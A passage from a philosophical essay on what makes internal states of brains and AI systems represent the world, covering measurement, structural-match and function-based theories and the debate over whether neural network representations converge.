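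If only measurement brings in facts about the surroundings, a device's sensors limit what it can tell apart. Cariani (1998) illustrates this with a program that sorts letters into As and Bs. The program records two features of each letter, and no straight line through a plot of those features separates the As from the Bs. Adding a third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined, makes the sorting easy. Computing on the recorded features cannot supply information they lack. In the greenhouse, a light sensor would let the network tell hot air from a sunlit bulb.

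Cariani concluded that a device gains new basic distinctions by gaining new sensors. His favourite example is a machine that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the late 1950s. Pask put platinum electrodes in a solution that picked up vibrations from outside. Filaments in the solution changed according to how well the machine performed, so in effect the machine grew its own sensors. In 1998, Cariani knew of no other artefact that had found for itself which features mattered.

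The same paper lists ways to gain distinctions while keeping the old sensors. A person with a Geiger counter can detect radiation by ear. A child pokes an object to see whether it moves. A nervous system can form new groups of cells that respond to patterns in signals it already receives. The greenhouse controller could similarly lower a blind over its thermometer for a few minutes and see whether the reading drops. The claim that only new sensors add distinctions is therefore stronger than Cariani's own account supports.

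### The argument in five premises

Neither Pattee nor Cariani sets out the strict measurement view as a formal argument, but their work suggests this one:

1. A state represents something in the surroundings only if something links the state to it.
2. Computation doesn't supply the link, because it only turns internal states into other internal states.
3. Action doesn't supply it.
4. Measurement does supply it.
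5. A match of structure doesn't supply it, and there are no other candidates.

Therefore, internal states represent the surroundings only through measurement.

### Does a state need a link to what it represents?

Gordon Worley would reject the question. In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he objects to the idea that a belief is true when it corresponds to reality, as a map corresponds to a territory, because it requires people to assume that a territory exists before they can judge what is true. He proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what people experience, which makes the map a set of predictions and the territory experience itself.

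One reply was that people need several tests of truth, including correspondence and prediction, and should use each to check the others. Another used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the grid is *N* by *N* cells, a list of *N*² on-or-off values completely describes that universe at each step. A creature made of these cells could never compile the list, but it could have good evidence about the rules every entry follows. Worley answered that the creature would only be inferring the list from inside, and might go badly wrong by relying on it.

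That answer concerns how the creature could know the list, and leaves open whether the list exists. The difference matters for the greenhouse forecast of 37 °C, which perfectly predicts the next reading on the sunny afternoon. Worley can say the forecast is still false, because anyone who walked in would feel that the air was cooler. But if nobody walks in, he has to appeal to what a visitor would have felt. That depends on the temperature of the air, which is part of the territory he wanted to do without.

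States can represent things that no one has measured, which is a more serious problem for the premise. The engineer's forecast, for example, is about the air half an hour ahead. Rosen thought such cases were typical of life, and wrote that a predictive model serves to "pull the future into the present". A state might also represent the core of a distant star or a fictional greenhouse on Mars.

A defender of the measurement view can answer each case. The forecast starts from a measured temperature, uses a rule drawn from past measurements, and can be checked later. Theories connect the star's core to light that astronomers can measure. Nobody has measured the Martian greenhouse, but the story combines ideas, such as "greenhouse" and "hot", that people formed by dealing with real things.

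These are good answers, but they change the view. Measurement now has to link a state only to the materials that make up its content, not to the thing it represents. How the system combines those materials also matters. The same measured 4 helps one unit represent the present air and another represent the future air, because the network uses it differently in each case. Measurement may be necessary at some point, but inference also contributes to content.

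### Can computation supply the link?

Information theory supports Cariani here. Let *X* be the state of the surroundings, *Y* a sensor's reading and *Z* an internal state that the system computes from *Y* alone. If *I* stands for the amount of information that one variable carries about another, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Computation can preserve or lose information about the surroundings, but it can't create any, so the network cannot recover the difference between 5 and 20 °C after the first step has discarded it.

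The limit applies to everything the sensor has delivered, not just its latest reading. Air in a greenhouse doesn't warm by ten degrees in a minute, but a thermometer may when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. A controller that stored its readings could learn to recognise the jump, and so tell a hot greenhouse from a sunlit thermometer without a new sensor. Cariani's dissertation criticises purely computational strategies as incapable of generating new primitives. That criticism is right about information missing from every reading, but too strong for categories that a system hasn't yet learned to use and could extract from its readings.

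In a neural network, it is also hard to say where measurement stops and computation starts. Pattee's *The Measurement Problem in Physics, Computation, and Brain Theories* (1992) compares a whole network to a complex measuring process, because both turn continuous patterns into definite symbols. He adds that the point at which a measurement is complete seems to be a matter of choice. Someone could count the "subtract 20" unit as part of the thermometer, like the scale painted on the glass.

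The greenhouse network learned the numbers 20 and 28 from earlier readings during training, so it would keep traces of past measurements even if someone unplugged its thermometer. A defender of the view that measurement is the only link can accept this and extend it to models that learn only from text, since text is partly a record of other people's measurements.

### Links that run through action

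Cariani and Pattee, the view's main sources, both reject the premise about action. Cariani says that a device's sensors and effectors (the parts it acts through) together determine what its internal states mean. Pattee treats control as the converse of measurement, because measurement turns physical states into symbols and control turns symbols into physical states.

Suppose someone replaces the greenhouse's thermometer with a timer that opens the vents at noon. The timer's "open" state is firmly connected to the vents by a motor, although nothing measures them. A defender of the view that measurement is the only link can reply that this state is only an instruction, and that finding out whether the vents opened would require a sensor.

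This reply defends a narrower view, that only states describing the surroundings need measurement. But what a state does can also affect what it describes. The owner's best reason for saying that "14 and 6" is about the air is that the state opens the vents, which cools the air. If the same state only switched on a warning light for faulty thermometers, the technician's interpretation would be more plausible. Measurement looks the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from what the state does.

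### What makes a faulty measurement faulty?

Even a measurement may not give a state the content that the measurement view needs. Cariani writes that measuring devices link symbols to states of the world or, more precisely, to interactions between the device and the world. On the sunny afternoon, that interaction is sunlight warming a bulb. The disjunction problem then returns, because if the state represents whatever the procedure actually responded to, it does not misrepresent anything.

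The defender will say that a procedure comes with conditions. A thermometer measures the air when it is in the shade, so leaving it in the sun is a misuse, and the reading of 34 isn't a proper measurement of the air. People treat instruments this way in practice, and the reply fits Tal's point that turning a reading into a result requires a model of the measuring process.

But something has to determine the conditions. The same device, in the same place, could reasonably be used to measure how hot sunlight makes a glass bulb. It counts as faulty because somebody installed it to measure the air, or because training shaped the network to keep the air cool. Comparing it with a shaded thermometer would reveal the ten-degree difference, but not whether the network's state is supposed to represent the temperature of the air or of the bulb.

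Pattee's own argument leads to the same conclusion. He holds that a complete physical description of a measuring device leaves out its function. In living things, he ties that function to the whole self-replicating cell, and says that a single folded protein has no function outside such a cell. Measurement can provide the causal chain from the air, through the bulb, to the network, but it takes a purpose to make the air, rather than the bulb, the thing the network can be wrong about. The function view is an attempt to explain where that purpose comes from, so it was premature to conclude, on the strict measurement view, that there were no candidates besides measurement.

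### Maps and how people make them

The remaining premise, that a match of structure doesn't supply the link, is more plausible. Bare structure is easy to match, as the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928, and a representation's causal history seems to contribute something to the link that structure cannot.

In another LessWrong post, *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, John Wentworth advises judging a belief's accuracy by the causal process that produced it. He borrows an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes down that the diamond is in box B and then collects every sign in favour of it. However good the arguments are, the contents of the boxes did not influence the conclusion.

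The arguer could still be right if the diamond happens to be in box B. Someone scribbling at random could, with extreme luck, draw a perfect street plan of New York. A map can therefore be accurate without a good process behind it, but a good process makes its accuracy more than luck and gives people a reason to trust it about streets they haven't checked.

Causal history can also determine what a map represents. If two towns have exactly the same street plan, a map drawn by a surveyor who walks through one of them matches both equally well, but it is a map of the town she surveyed. If a road closes there the next day, the map is out of date, even though it still matches the other town. The same question arises about a network's state when two greenhouses are identical, and the obvious answer is that the state is about the one where the network's thermometer hangs.

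Wentworth doesn't think the causal story is complete. When Google makes a street map from photographs of New York, it throws away almost everything in them, and he wants a theory of how the map can still be accurate. Some people replied that a map is accurate if people can navigate with it, or if it predicts well for its intended purpose. Wentworth agreed that purpose and prediction were basically the whole explanation, but said that the process of making the map determines how well it will predict.

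Another reply appealed to homomorphisms, which are mappings that preserve relations but allow several things to share one image. A topographic map leaves out trees and houses, but wherever it shows one point as higher than another, the ground at the first point is higher. Matching structure therefore explains how the map can be accurate despite the lost detail. The photographs make Google's map a map of New York, but its accuracy depends on whether streets that cross on the map also cross in the city.

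## Is it enough that internal structure matches structure in the world?

A street map can be accurate because its structure matches that of the streets. The correspondence view holds that an internal state is about its surroundings because of the same kind of match, whether or not anyone has measured those surroundings.

As before, *f* assigns one thing in the world to each internal state. A relation V between states matches a relation H between things when, for every pair of states *a* and *b*, V(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does. In its simplest form, the correspondence view says that whenever V matches H, state *a* represents *f*(*a*), and the fact that V holds between *a* and *b* represents that H holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). The definition of a match does not specify which relation H must be.

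### Four states and four rooms

A robot moves around four rooms in a row, labelled A, B, C and D from west to east. Its software has four states, also in a line. It can pass directly between states 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, but not between any other pair. Of the 24 ways to assign a different room to each state, two preserve the structure by matching neighbouring states to neighbouring rooms. One assigns states 1, 2, 3 and 4 to rooms A, B, C and D, and the other assigns them to D, C, B and A.

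Suppose neighbouring states must be assigned to adjacent rooms. State 1 has only one neighbour, so its room must be at one end of the row, either A or D. That choice determines the other rooms, so two assignments work. States 1 to 4 get either A, B, C, D or D, C, B, A, in that order. If earlier states must also be assigned to rooms further west, only the first assignment works.

If any relation among the rooms is allowed, including one made up for the purpose, all 24 assignments preserve the structure. For example, suppose states 1 to 4 are assigned rooms C, A, D and B, and two rooms are "linked" if they are C and A, A and D, or D and B. Two states are then neighbours if and only if their rooms are linked, even though no two linked rooms are next to each other. A relation can be defined in the same way for every other assignment.

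Though it looks contrived, "linked" is as good a relation as "next to" if a relation is nothing more than a set of ordered pairs, which is how logicians often treat it. Shea makes the same point in the other direction with a group of macaques, starting from their ranking. However someone assigns internal states to the monkeys, some relation among the states mirrors that ranking. A match this easy to find can't explain why a state represents one thing rather than another.

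### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Max Newman used this point in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued a year earlier that people can know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Newman replied that people would then know only that some relation arranges the things in that world in a certain pattern. Any collection with enough members has such a relation, so people could discover only how many things there are. Learning that some relation puts the rooms in a line tells the robot only that there are four of them, since some relation also puts any four spoons in a line. Russell conceded the point in a letter and explained that he had never really meant that structure is all we know.

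Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he showed how to start from an interpretation that everyone accepts and build a rival to it. Suppose that the robot keeps records such as "the room for state 1 is next to the room for state 2", which is normally about A and B. If we shuffle the rooms so that this record is about C and A, and reinterpret "next to" as "linked", every record keeps its truth value. Adding more records doesn't rule out the rival, because the same reinterpretation applies to each new one. Putnam's own example reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" as a sentence about cherries and trees that is true in exactly the same circumstances.

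The natural reply is that state 1 is about room A because being in room A puts the robot in state 1. Putnam answered that the shuffle can reinterpret the word "puts" like any other. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1984 that this misunderstands the reply. A causal theory of reference requires that the room actually cause the state, and whether it does doesn't depend on what anyone takes the word "cause" to mean.

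Lewis seems to be right about this. But his answer doesn't save the simple correspondence view, because the causal link, rather than the match, now determines which room state 1 is about.

### Would more structure help?

A defender could point out that a language model has far more than four states, and richer structures do, to some extent, leave fewer ways to match. Suppose five rooms stand in a row with doors between neighbours, and a sixth room opens onto both the second and the third. Six states with the same pattern of connections can be paired one-to-one with the rooms in 720 ways, but only one pairing preserves "has a door to", so the mirror image no longer works.

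But if any relation among the rooms is allowed, all 720 assignments of states to rooms work. The six states would also match a second building with the same floor plan just as well.

The defender therefore needs a principled reason to count doors and exclude links. One option is to allow only natural relations, roughly those that scientists or ordinary people already recognise. Shea thinks requiring natural relations both between the internal states and in the world would exclude too much, and would still need a justification. He and many others look instead at which relations the system uses.

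### Matches that a system uses

Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some mapping. The Survey of India was still an achievement because it produced paper maps on which a relation that people readily notice, distance on the page, matched one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

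Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out a widely accepted account of what makes a match useful in this way. For the match itself he follows Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Some parts of the internal structure have to pair off one-to-one with some parts of the target, and a single relation on one side has to go with a single relation on the other throughout. A map that showed some distances by spacing and others by how dark the cities' dots were would fail. Paweł Gładziejewski makes such a match the first of four conditions, which later defenders have largely kept:

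1. The internal structure matches the target's structure.
2. The match guides what the system does about the target.
3. It can do so while the system is cut off from the target, as when a hiker plans her route at home.
4. The system can detect the errors that the structure leads it into, as when the hiker reaches a river that her map doesn't show.

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski explain the second condition causally. If the match guides action, the system should succeed more often when the match improves and less often when it degrades. This rules out "linked". Under the assignment C, A, D, B, neighbouring states match linked rooms perfectly, but a robot that relied on this match would try to go straight from C to A and hit a wall.

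Shea sets similar conditions, but a different one for each side of the match. Later processing must be systematically sensitive to the internal relation V. The corresponding relation in the world, H, must matter to the tasks that selection or training shaped the system to perform. If the match then directly explains how the system performs those tasks, it determines what V represents.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls show how a match can fail these conditions. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can easily define a relation among the calls that mirrors "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call relies on the correlation between that call and eagles. It doesn't compare the call with the other two, so the matching relation among the calls represents nothing.

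The greenhouse controller fails for the same reason. The number in its "subtract 20" unit is larger when the air is hotter, so there is a match, but the network never compares one state with another. A controller that compared the present reading with one from ten minutes earlier, and opened the vents further when the air was warming faster, would be sensitive to a relation between its states and could use the match.

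### The map in a rat's hippocampus

Most defenders use the rat's hippocampus as their main example. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One cell might fire only in the top right corner of a square arena, and another only halfway down the left side. Together, the place cells indicate the rat's location very accurately.

This alone doesn't make a map, because the cells could work as separate detectors and they aren't arranged in the brain like the places they respond to. But as the rat explores, cells for nearby places come to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, its cells fire in sequences that trace routes through the arena, including routes to places where it has found food.

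The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and follows the shortest. This works only because cells that activate one another respond to nearby places. If someone scrambled the connections between cells but left each cell responding to its usual place, the rat would still know where it was but would choose bad routes.

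The rat's use of the cells answers Newman's objection by picking out the relations that matter. Many relations among the cells, and many among the places, match something. But the rat's brain is sensitive to which cells activate which, rather than, say, their colour. Among the places, nearness is the relation that matters for reaching food quickly.

Shea holds that each cell represents its place because its firing correlates with the rat's being there, and that the match determines only what the relations between cells represent. In the four-room example, correlation and the match are both useful. With "next to" as the relation, the match leaves two ways to pair the robot's states with the rooms, one the reverse of the other. If being in room A reliably produces state 1, only one of these remains, and states 2, 3 and 4 must stand for B, C and D.

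One link to the world can therefore give content to states that have no such link of their own. Shea gives the similar example of a new place cell that joins the network before it responds to any location. Its connections to the other cells would already determine which place it represents. This is a problem for the strict measurement view, on which every state needs its own measurement, but it also means that matching structure gives states content only once something like measurement has linked at least one of them to the world.

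Shea thinks it is at least conceivable that an accidental match with something in the world could give an internal structure content. Neural activity can settle by itself into a fast repeating cycle, and a cycle of ten stages would happen to match ten stages in the life of a perennial plant. If a brain began to use the cycle to work out the relative lengths of the plant's stages, the match would give the cycle content, although the plant had no part in producing it. The example is coherent, but the brain would need some way to apply the cycle to plants rather than to anything else with ten stages, and some feedback that rewarded doing so. An accidental match could therefore be enough to start with, provided that use then connects it to the plant.

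### Making room for error

If the match had to be exact, V would hold between two states only when H held between the corresponding things, and V could never misrepresent them. Shea therefore allows approximate matches. A delay between two place cells might represent that two places are 10 cm apart when they are 11 cm apart, and the rat will still find a nearly optimal route.

Approximate matches bring back some of the old problem because there are so many of them. Choosing the most accurate one would be a mistake. Suppose the connections between place cells happened to match differences in brightness more closely than they match distances. They would still represent distances, because distances directly explain how the rat reaches the food, while brightness could explain it only by being correlated with distance.

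Shea's rough test for the right match is to ask which one would most improve performance if it were more accurate. He applies it to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in which people learned to change one cartoon bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its neck and legs. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched how much the birds differed in the two lengths combined. The test favours this match, because a more accurate match with leg length alone would help people only somewhat with the task, and a more accurate match with the overall size of the picture would hardly help.

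The test requires knowing the system's goal. On Shea's account, the system's history of selection or learning determines that goal, so the correspondence view already partly depends on the function view.

### Does the match do the work?

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, argues that "using a match" covers too many different things. He compares five increasingly strict definitions and finds a mechanism that meets each:

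| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses each state | A cell in a cricket's ear that fires at the ultrasound of a hunting bat |
| The system also uses relations between states | A bee that learns to connect yellow with nectar |
| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Brain cells that may fire in step to mark "yellow" and "round" as features of one object |
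| The system performs various mathematical operations on its states | An insect that finds food by comparing its view with a stored snapshot |
| It can do this without current input | The rat's place cells |

The cricket's cell meets only the loosest definition. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when a bat is near. If a drug made it fire 100 times faster instead, the relation between the cell's two states would change, but the cricket would escape just as often, so the cricket doesn't use that relation. The cell is a simple detector, which is what defenders of structural representation wanted to exclude. The second definition excludes the cricket's cell but admits the bee's mechanism, which may be little more than two connected detectors.

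The stricter definitions do better, but Artiga suspects that the match isn't what makes the difference. Place cells and cricket cells both depend on some match, but only place cells look like a clear case of representation. He argues that a better explanation is rats' ability to use place cells to plan when the places aren't in view, since standing for absent things is a large part of what people mean by representation. The added requirements also don't reliably occur together. Even a detector can work without current input, as a body clock does when it keeps time for days without daylight.

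This is a good argument against the claim that exploiting a match makes a mechanism a clear example of a representation. It is weaker against the claim that a match helps determine content, which Artiga sets aside. Planning at a distance may well explain why place cells count as representations. But the exploited match, not planning at a distance, explains why their connections represent nearness rather than brightness.

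Facchin's objection is empirical. Many philosophers of neuroscience hold both that brains contain representations and that a good explanation of behaviour describes the parts of a mechanism and what they cause. But content does not seem able to cause anything. Structural representations might resolve this conflict, because a structure's physical shape can affect behaviour and is also what matches the target. Facchin replies that if structural representations are real parts of the brain, neuroscientists should be able to observe them. He looks for them in the responses of single neurons, in maps across the surface of the brain, and in spaces of possible activity patterns, and argues that none of these meets the conditions. If he is right, neuroscientists would have to give up either representations or mechanistic explanation.

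A lot depends on how strict those conditions are. Facchin requires a one-to-one pairing, which a cell that fired in two different rooms would violate, like a dot on a map that stood for both Paris and Rome. Shea's version is looser in some ways, because two cells can represent the same place and the relations need to match only approximately. But his *f* still assigns each state a single thing, so he couldn't simply accept a cell that stood for two places.

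### A network of matches

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend structural representation against Facchin and other critics by moving from single matches to networks of them. They take their definition of a match from a mathematical theory of information flow by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, which compares two ways of classifying things. Consider software that reads typewritten pages. One classification sorts ink marks by shape, and the other sorts characters in a computer file by letter. One function takes each character back to the ink mark it came from, and another takes each shape to a letter. The classifications match when, for every character and every shape,

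the character's ink mark has that shape if and only if the character is the corresponding letter.

Real typewriters smudge, so Mamak and Miłkowski also allow partial matches, in which the condition holds for at least some characters and shapes. Almost any two classifications would meet that minimum, so how close the match is and how it is used must matter most.

Their main idea is that a brain can maintain several such matches at once and check them against one another. When two disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong and change what it is ready to do. Content then affects behaviour, which Facchin's critique seemed to deny, because the system responds to whether its information is consistent and not just to the shape of a single structure.

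A second thermometer in the shade would do this for the greenhouse. The controller would get 34 from one and 24 from the other, and could keep the vents shut until they agreed. This improves the system and gives it something like Gładziejewski's fourth condition, but it doesn't answer Putnam. If someone shuffles the rooms in the same way for all the robot's maps, the maps will agree with one another as well as before. Mamak and Miłkowski can reply that the maps also have to guide action, and a robot can't walk through a shuffled building. But then the action connects the maps to the rooms, however many maps there are.

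### When AI models agree with one another

Mamak and Miłkowski apply their framework to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. A researcher shows someone a set of pictures, tabulates how much the brain's responses differ for each pair, and compares that table with another table for the same pictures. Computer scientists use related methods to compare AI models.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that a single ideal reality lies behind appearances. Much of their evidence comes from comparing image models with text models.

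The main measure counts shared neighbours. Take a set of photographs with captions, and give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For one photograph, find the *k* others whose internal states in the vision model are closest to its own. Then find the *k* captions closest to its caption in the language model. If *k* is 10 and three of the pairs appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all *m* pairs:

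score = (1/*mk*) × Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)|,

where N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of pair *i* in the two models. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become larger and do better on standard tests. They explained this by saying that there is one world behind both the photographs and the captions, and that capable models come to approximate it.

Newman's objection doesn't apply to this measure. The researchers can't choose which photograph goes with which caption, because each caption already belongs to its photograph. They can't invent a relation either, because they decide in advance to use closeness. A score higher than chance would produce is therefore a real finding about the two models.

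### How much agreement is chance?

That condition turns out to matter a great deal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. For shared neighbours, the expected score for two unrelated models is

*k*/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,001 pairs and 10 neighbours, that is 0.01, and the size of the models makes no difference.

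Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. The best known, centred kernel alignment, makes a table for each model of how similar its states are for every pair of inputs, adjusts each table for its averages, and scores how closely the tables agree, with 1 as the maximum. Here the number of activations per input, or the model's width, does matter. Before normalisation, the expected score for two unrelated models of widths *d*₁ and *d*₂ is

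*d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1),

under simple assumptions about the data. With 1,001 inputs and 1,000 activations in each model, this comes to 1,000 instead of zero. Normalising brings the number down but leaves a baseline that grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs.

Model depth adds another bias, because researchers often don't know which layers to compare. They compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances to get a high score by chance, and two with 24 layers each give 576.

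Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-paired the inputs many times, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the score each time. A high value among these shuffled scores became the threshold *c*. The corrected score is zero if the original score *s* is below *c*, and otherwise

(*s* − *c*)/(*s*_max − *c*),

where *s*_max is the highest possible score. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.25. Where researchers report the best pair of layers, the procedure also picks the best pair after every shuffle.

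After the correction, the convergence shown by whole-pattern measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained significant, even between vision and language models, but agreement about how far away those neighbours are did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may remove too much. When it uses the best pair of layers, the chance level itself can rise with model size and hide a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, and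 prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that whether the whole pattern converges is still an open question.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how researchers measure it. Shi and colleagues discuss another 2026 study, by Koepke and colleagues, in which the overlap collapsed on larger sets of inputs. This is partly because the test becomes much finer as the set grows. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of about 1,000 inputs but only 0.01% of about 100,000. In several of Shi and colleagues' tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

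These disagreements are partly about which relation counts, as with the four rooms. If three pictures are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model and at 1, 4 and 9 in another, the order of its neighbours is the same in both models but the distances differ. Saying that the models share "the" structure of reality would be misleading without specifying which relation they share.

### From agreement to content

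Landau and Keren argue that even if the strongest version is true, and all capable models agree about every distance, this wouldn't establish what their states represent. The measures compare one model's states with another's. They don't distinguish a state that represents dogs from one that represents a typical pattern of light reflected by dogs, or correct states from errors that both models make. The evidence fits the more modest conclusion that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

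Suppose two different controllers are wired to the same thermometer, which sits in the sun and reads ten degrees above the air temperature. Their internal states could agree all afternoon. If those states represent the air temperature, both are wrong by ten degrees, and if they represent the thermometer's reading, both are correct. The agreement between the controllers doesn't settle which of these they represent. Regnault faced the same limit when he showed that air thermometers agreed with one another, since this did not prove that they gave the true temperature.

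Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but this seems to read too much into that work. Its correction deals with chance similarity between two models, which more inputs or a better baseline can reduce. The disjunction problem would remain even if every similarity were real.

Defenders of the hypothesis can strengthen their argument by pointing out that vision models and language models learn from very different data, so a mistake that came from one kind of data shouldn't appear in models trained on the other. We trust gas, alcohol and electrical thermometers when they agree for a similar reason, and it is a good reason to think that something outside the models explains their agreement. But people wrote the captions after looking at the photographs, so the agreement might come from the objects in the photographs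 or from what people notice and choose to mention about them.

Landau and Keren suggest asking what the shared states do in each model, and whether it makes sense to assign content to a state apart from any task. The greenhouse example supports them, because every measure of alignment would give two identical networks a perfect score even if one opened the vents and the other only switched on the warning light for faulty thermometers.

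## What makes an internal state mistaken about one thing and not correct about another?

We can try to explain what a state represents by what it carries information about, before considering what it does in the system. The simplest version, that a state represents whatever it is most reliably correlated with, can't account for ordinary mistakes.

Suppose a network watches a field through a camera, and 1,000 animals pass in a month. One of its units, the horse detector, fires 100 times. It fires for all 90 horses and for all 10 cows that pass at night, when the camera picks up little more than a large four-legged outline. It fires at nothing else. Its owner would say that it was right 90 times and wrong 10 times. But the probabilities are

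P(horse | fires) = 90/100 = 0.9

P(horse or cow at night | fires) = 100/100 = 1.

If the content is whatever correlates best with the firing, the detector represents "horse or cow at night" and was right all 100 times. This is the disjunction problem, and it arises whatever the numbers are. Shea points out that P(A or B | R) is never less than P(A | R), so adding an alternative never weakens the correlation.

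Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, does fall when a pointless alternative such as "or sheep" is added. But it is still higher for the disjunction here than for "horse" alone. The detector's output carries 0.47 bits about whether the animal is either a horse or a cow at night, and only 0.39 bits about whether it is a horse.

Counting only what sets off the detector in good conditions, such as daylight, doesn't settle whether its content is "horse" or "horse or cow at night". In daylight the detector fires only at horses, but every horse is also a "horse or cow at night", so these firings fit both contents equally well. It would also be circular to say that daylight conditions are good because the detector gets things right in them.

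### The animal, the light or the image

A second problem is that the detector may correlate better with the image than with the horse. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image in the camera, and the image sets off the detector. If the detector fires exactly when a certain outline appears in the image, then P(outline | fires) is 1, and the detector correlates best with the outline. The night cows produced that outline too, so if the outline is what the detector represents, the detector was again never wrong.

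Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, and it applies to people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing a chair across a room. You see a solid object at a distance rather than a pattern of light or of firing in your retinas. Otherwise, you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

### Giving the state a job

Fred Dretske's proposed solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The detector could have the function of indicating horses and fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump.

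Dretske saw that this left the problem of distance unsolved. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can steer them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnets misrepresent where the oxygen-free water is if their function is to indicate that, but they are working perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured both functions, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

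Dretske therefore added a condition about learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could represent instead of that thing. A person can learn to recognise a horse by its smell, its hoofbeats or a neighbour's shout. But at any moment she has learned only finitely many signs, and critics dispute whether the possibility of learning more makes a difference. The condition also seems to rule out content in innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

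Jerry Fodor, whose work gave the disjunction problem its name, tried to solve it without appealing to functions. His proposal, asymmetric dependence, is that errors depend on successes but not the other way round. Cows at night make a person think "horse" only because horses do. If horses had never had that effect, cows that looked like them wouldn't either. But horses would still have it even if better lighting stopped the cows from having it.

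This is plausible for someone who learned the word "horse" from horses, but less clear for the detector. An engineer could make it ignore anything with horns, so that it responds to horses but not cows, or require horns, so that it does the reverse. Nothing in the detector itself makes one change more relevant than the other.

Fodor's theory also has trouble with distance, because it implies that the detector represents the outline rather than the horse. If the outline no longer set off the detector, horses wouldn't either. But if horses stopped producing the outline, perhaps because they wore bulky coats, the outline would still set it off. So the horses' effect on the detector depends on the outline's effect, and not the reverse. Fodor replied that no fixed list of images plays this role in people, but that reply doesn't help with the detector, where a single outline does.

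### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. On her account, the state represents the condition that had to hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they survived.

Her examples include beavers, which slap their tails on the water to warn others, who then dive for cover. Suppose only 5 of every 100 splashes occur when there is danger. Splashes then correlate poorly with danger, but diving needlessly does little harm, whereas missing a predator may be fatal. The splash still means danger, because those five occasions explain why beavers evolved to respond to it. By the same reasoning, a horse detector that fired at 10 horses and 90 cows could still represent horses.

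Millikan's account also addresses why a signal represents a distant object rather than something nearer in the causal chain. Snapping at small, dark, moving things kept the frog's ancestors alive when those things were food. Light and retinal images don't feed a frog, so the signal that triggers the snap represents frog food.

Some critics say this makes the content too specific. A frog that catches an infected fly may die, so perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes never received information about infections or crows, so they could not have the function of producing signals that match such facts.

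Karen Neander thought that a frog's eyes receive no information about food value. On her account, a perceptual state represents what selection shaped the system to respond to, and a system can only respond to what affects it. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. She says it represents that object rather than the light reaching the eye because selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

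The two accounts disagree about what counts as an error. When a frog snaps at a black pellet, Millikan counts the signal as false and Neander counts it as true. Neander still allows for errors, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. But on her account our detector probably represents large four-legged things, so its responses to cows at night weren't mistakes.

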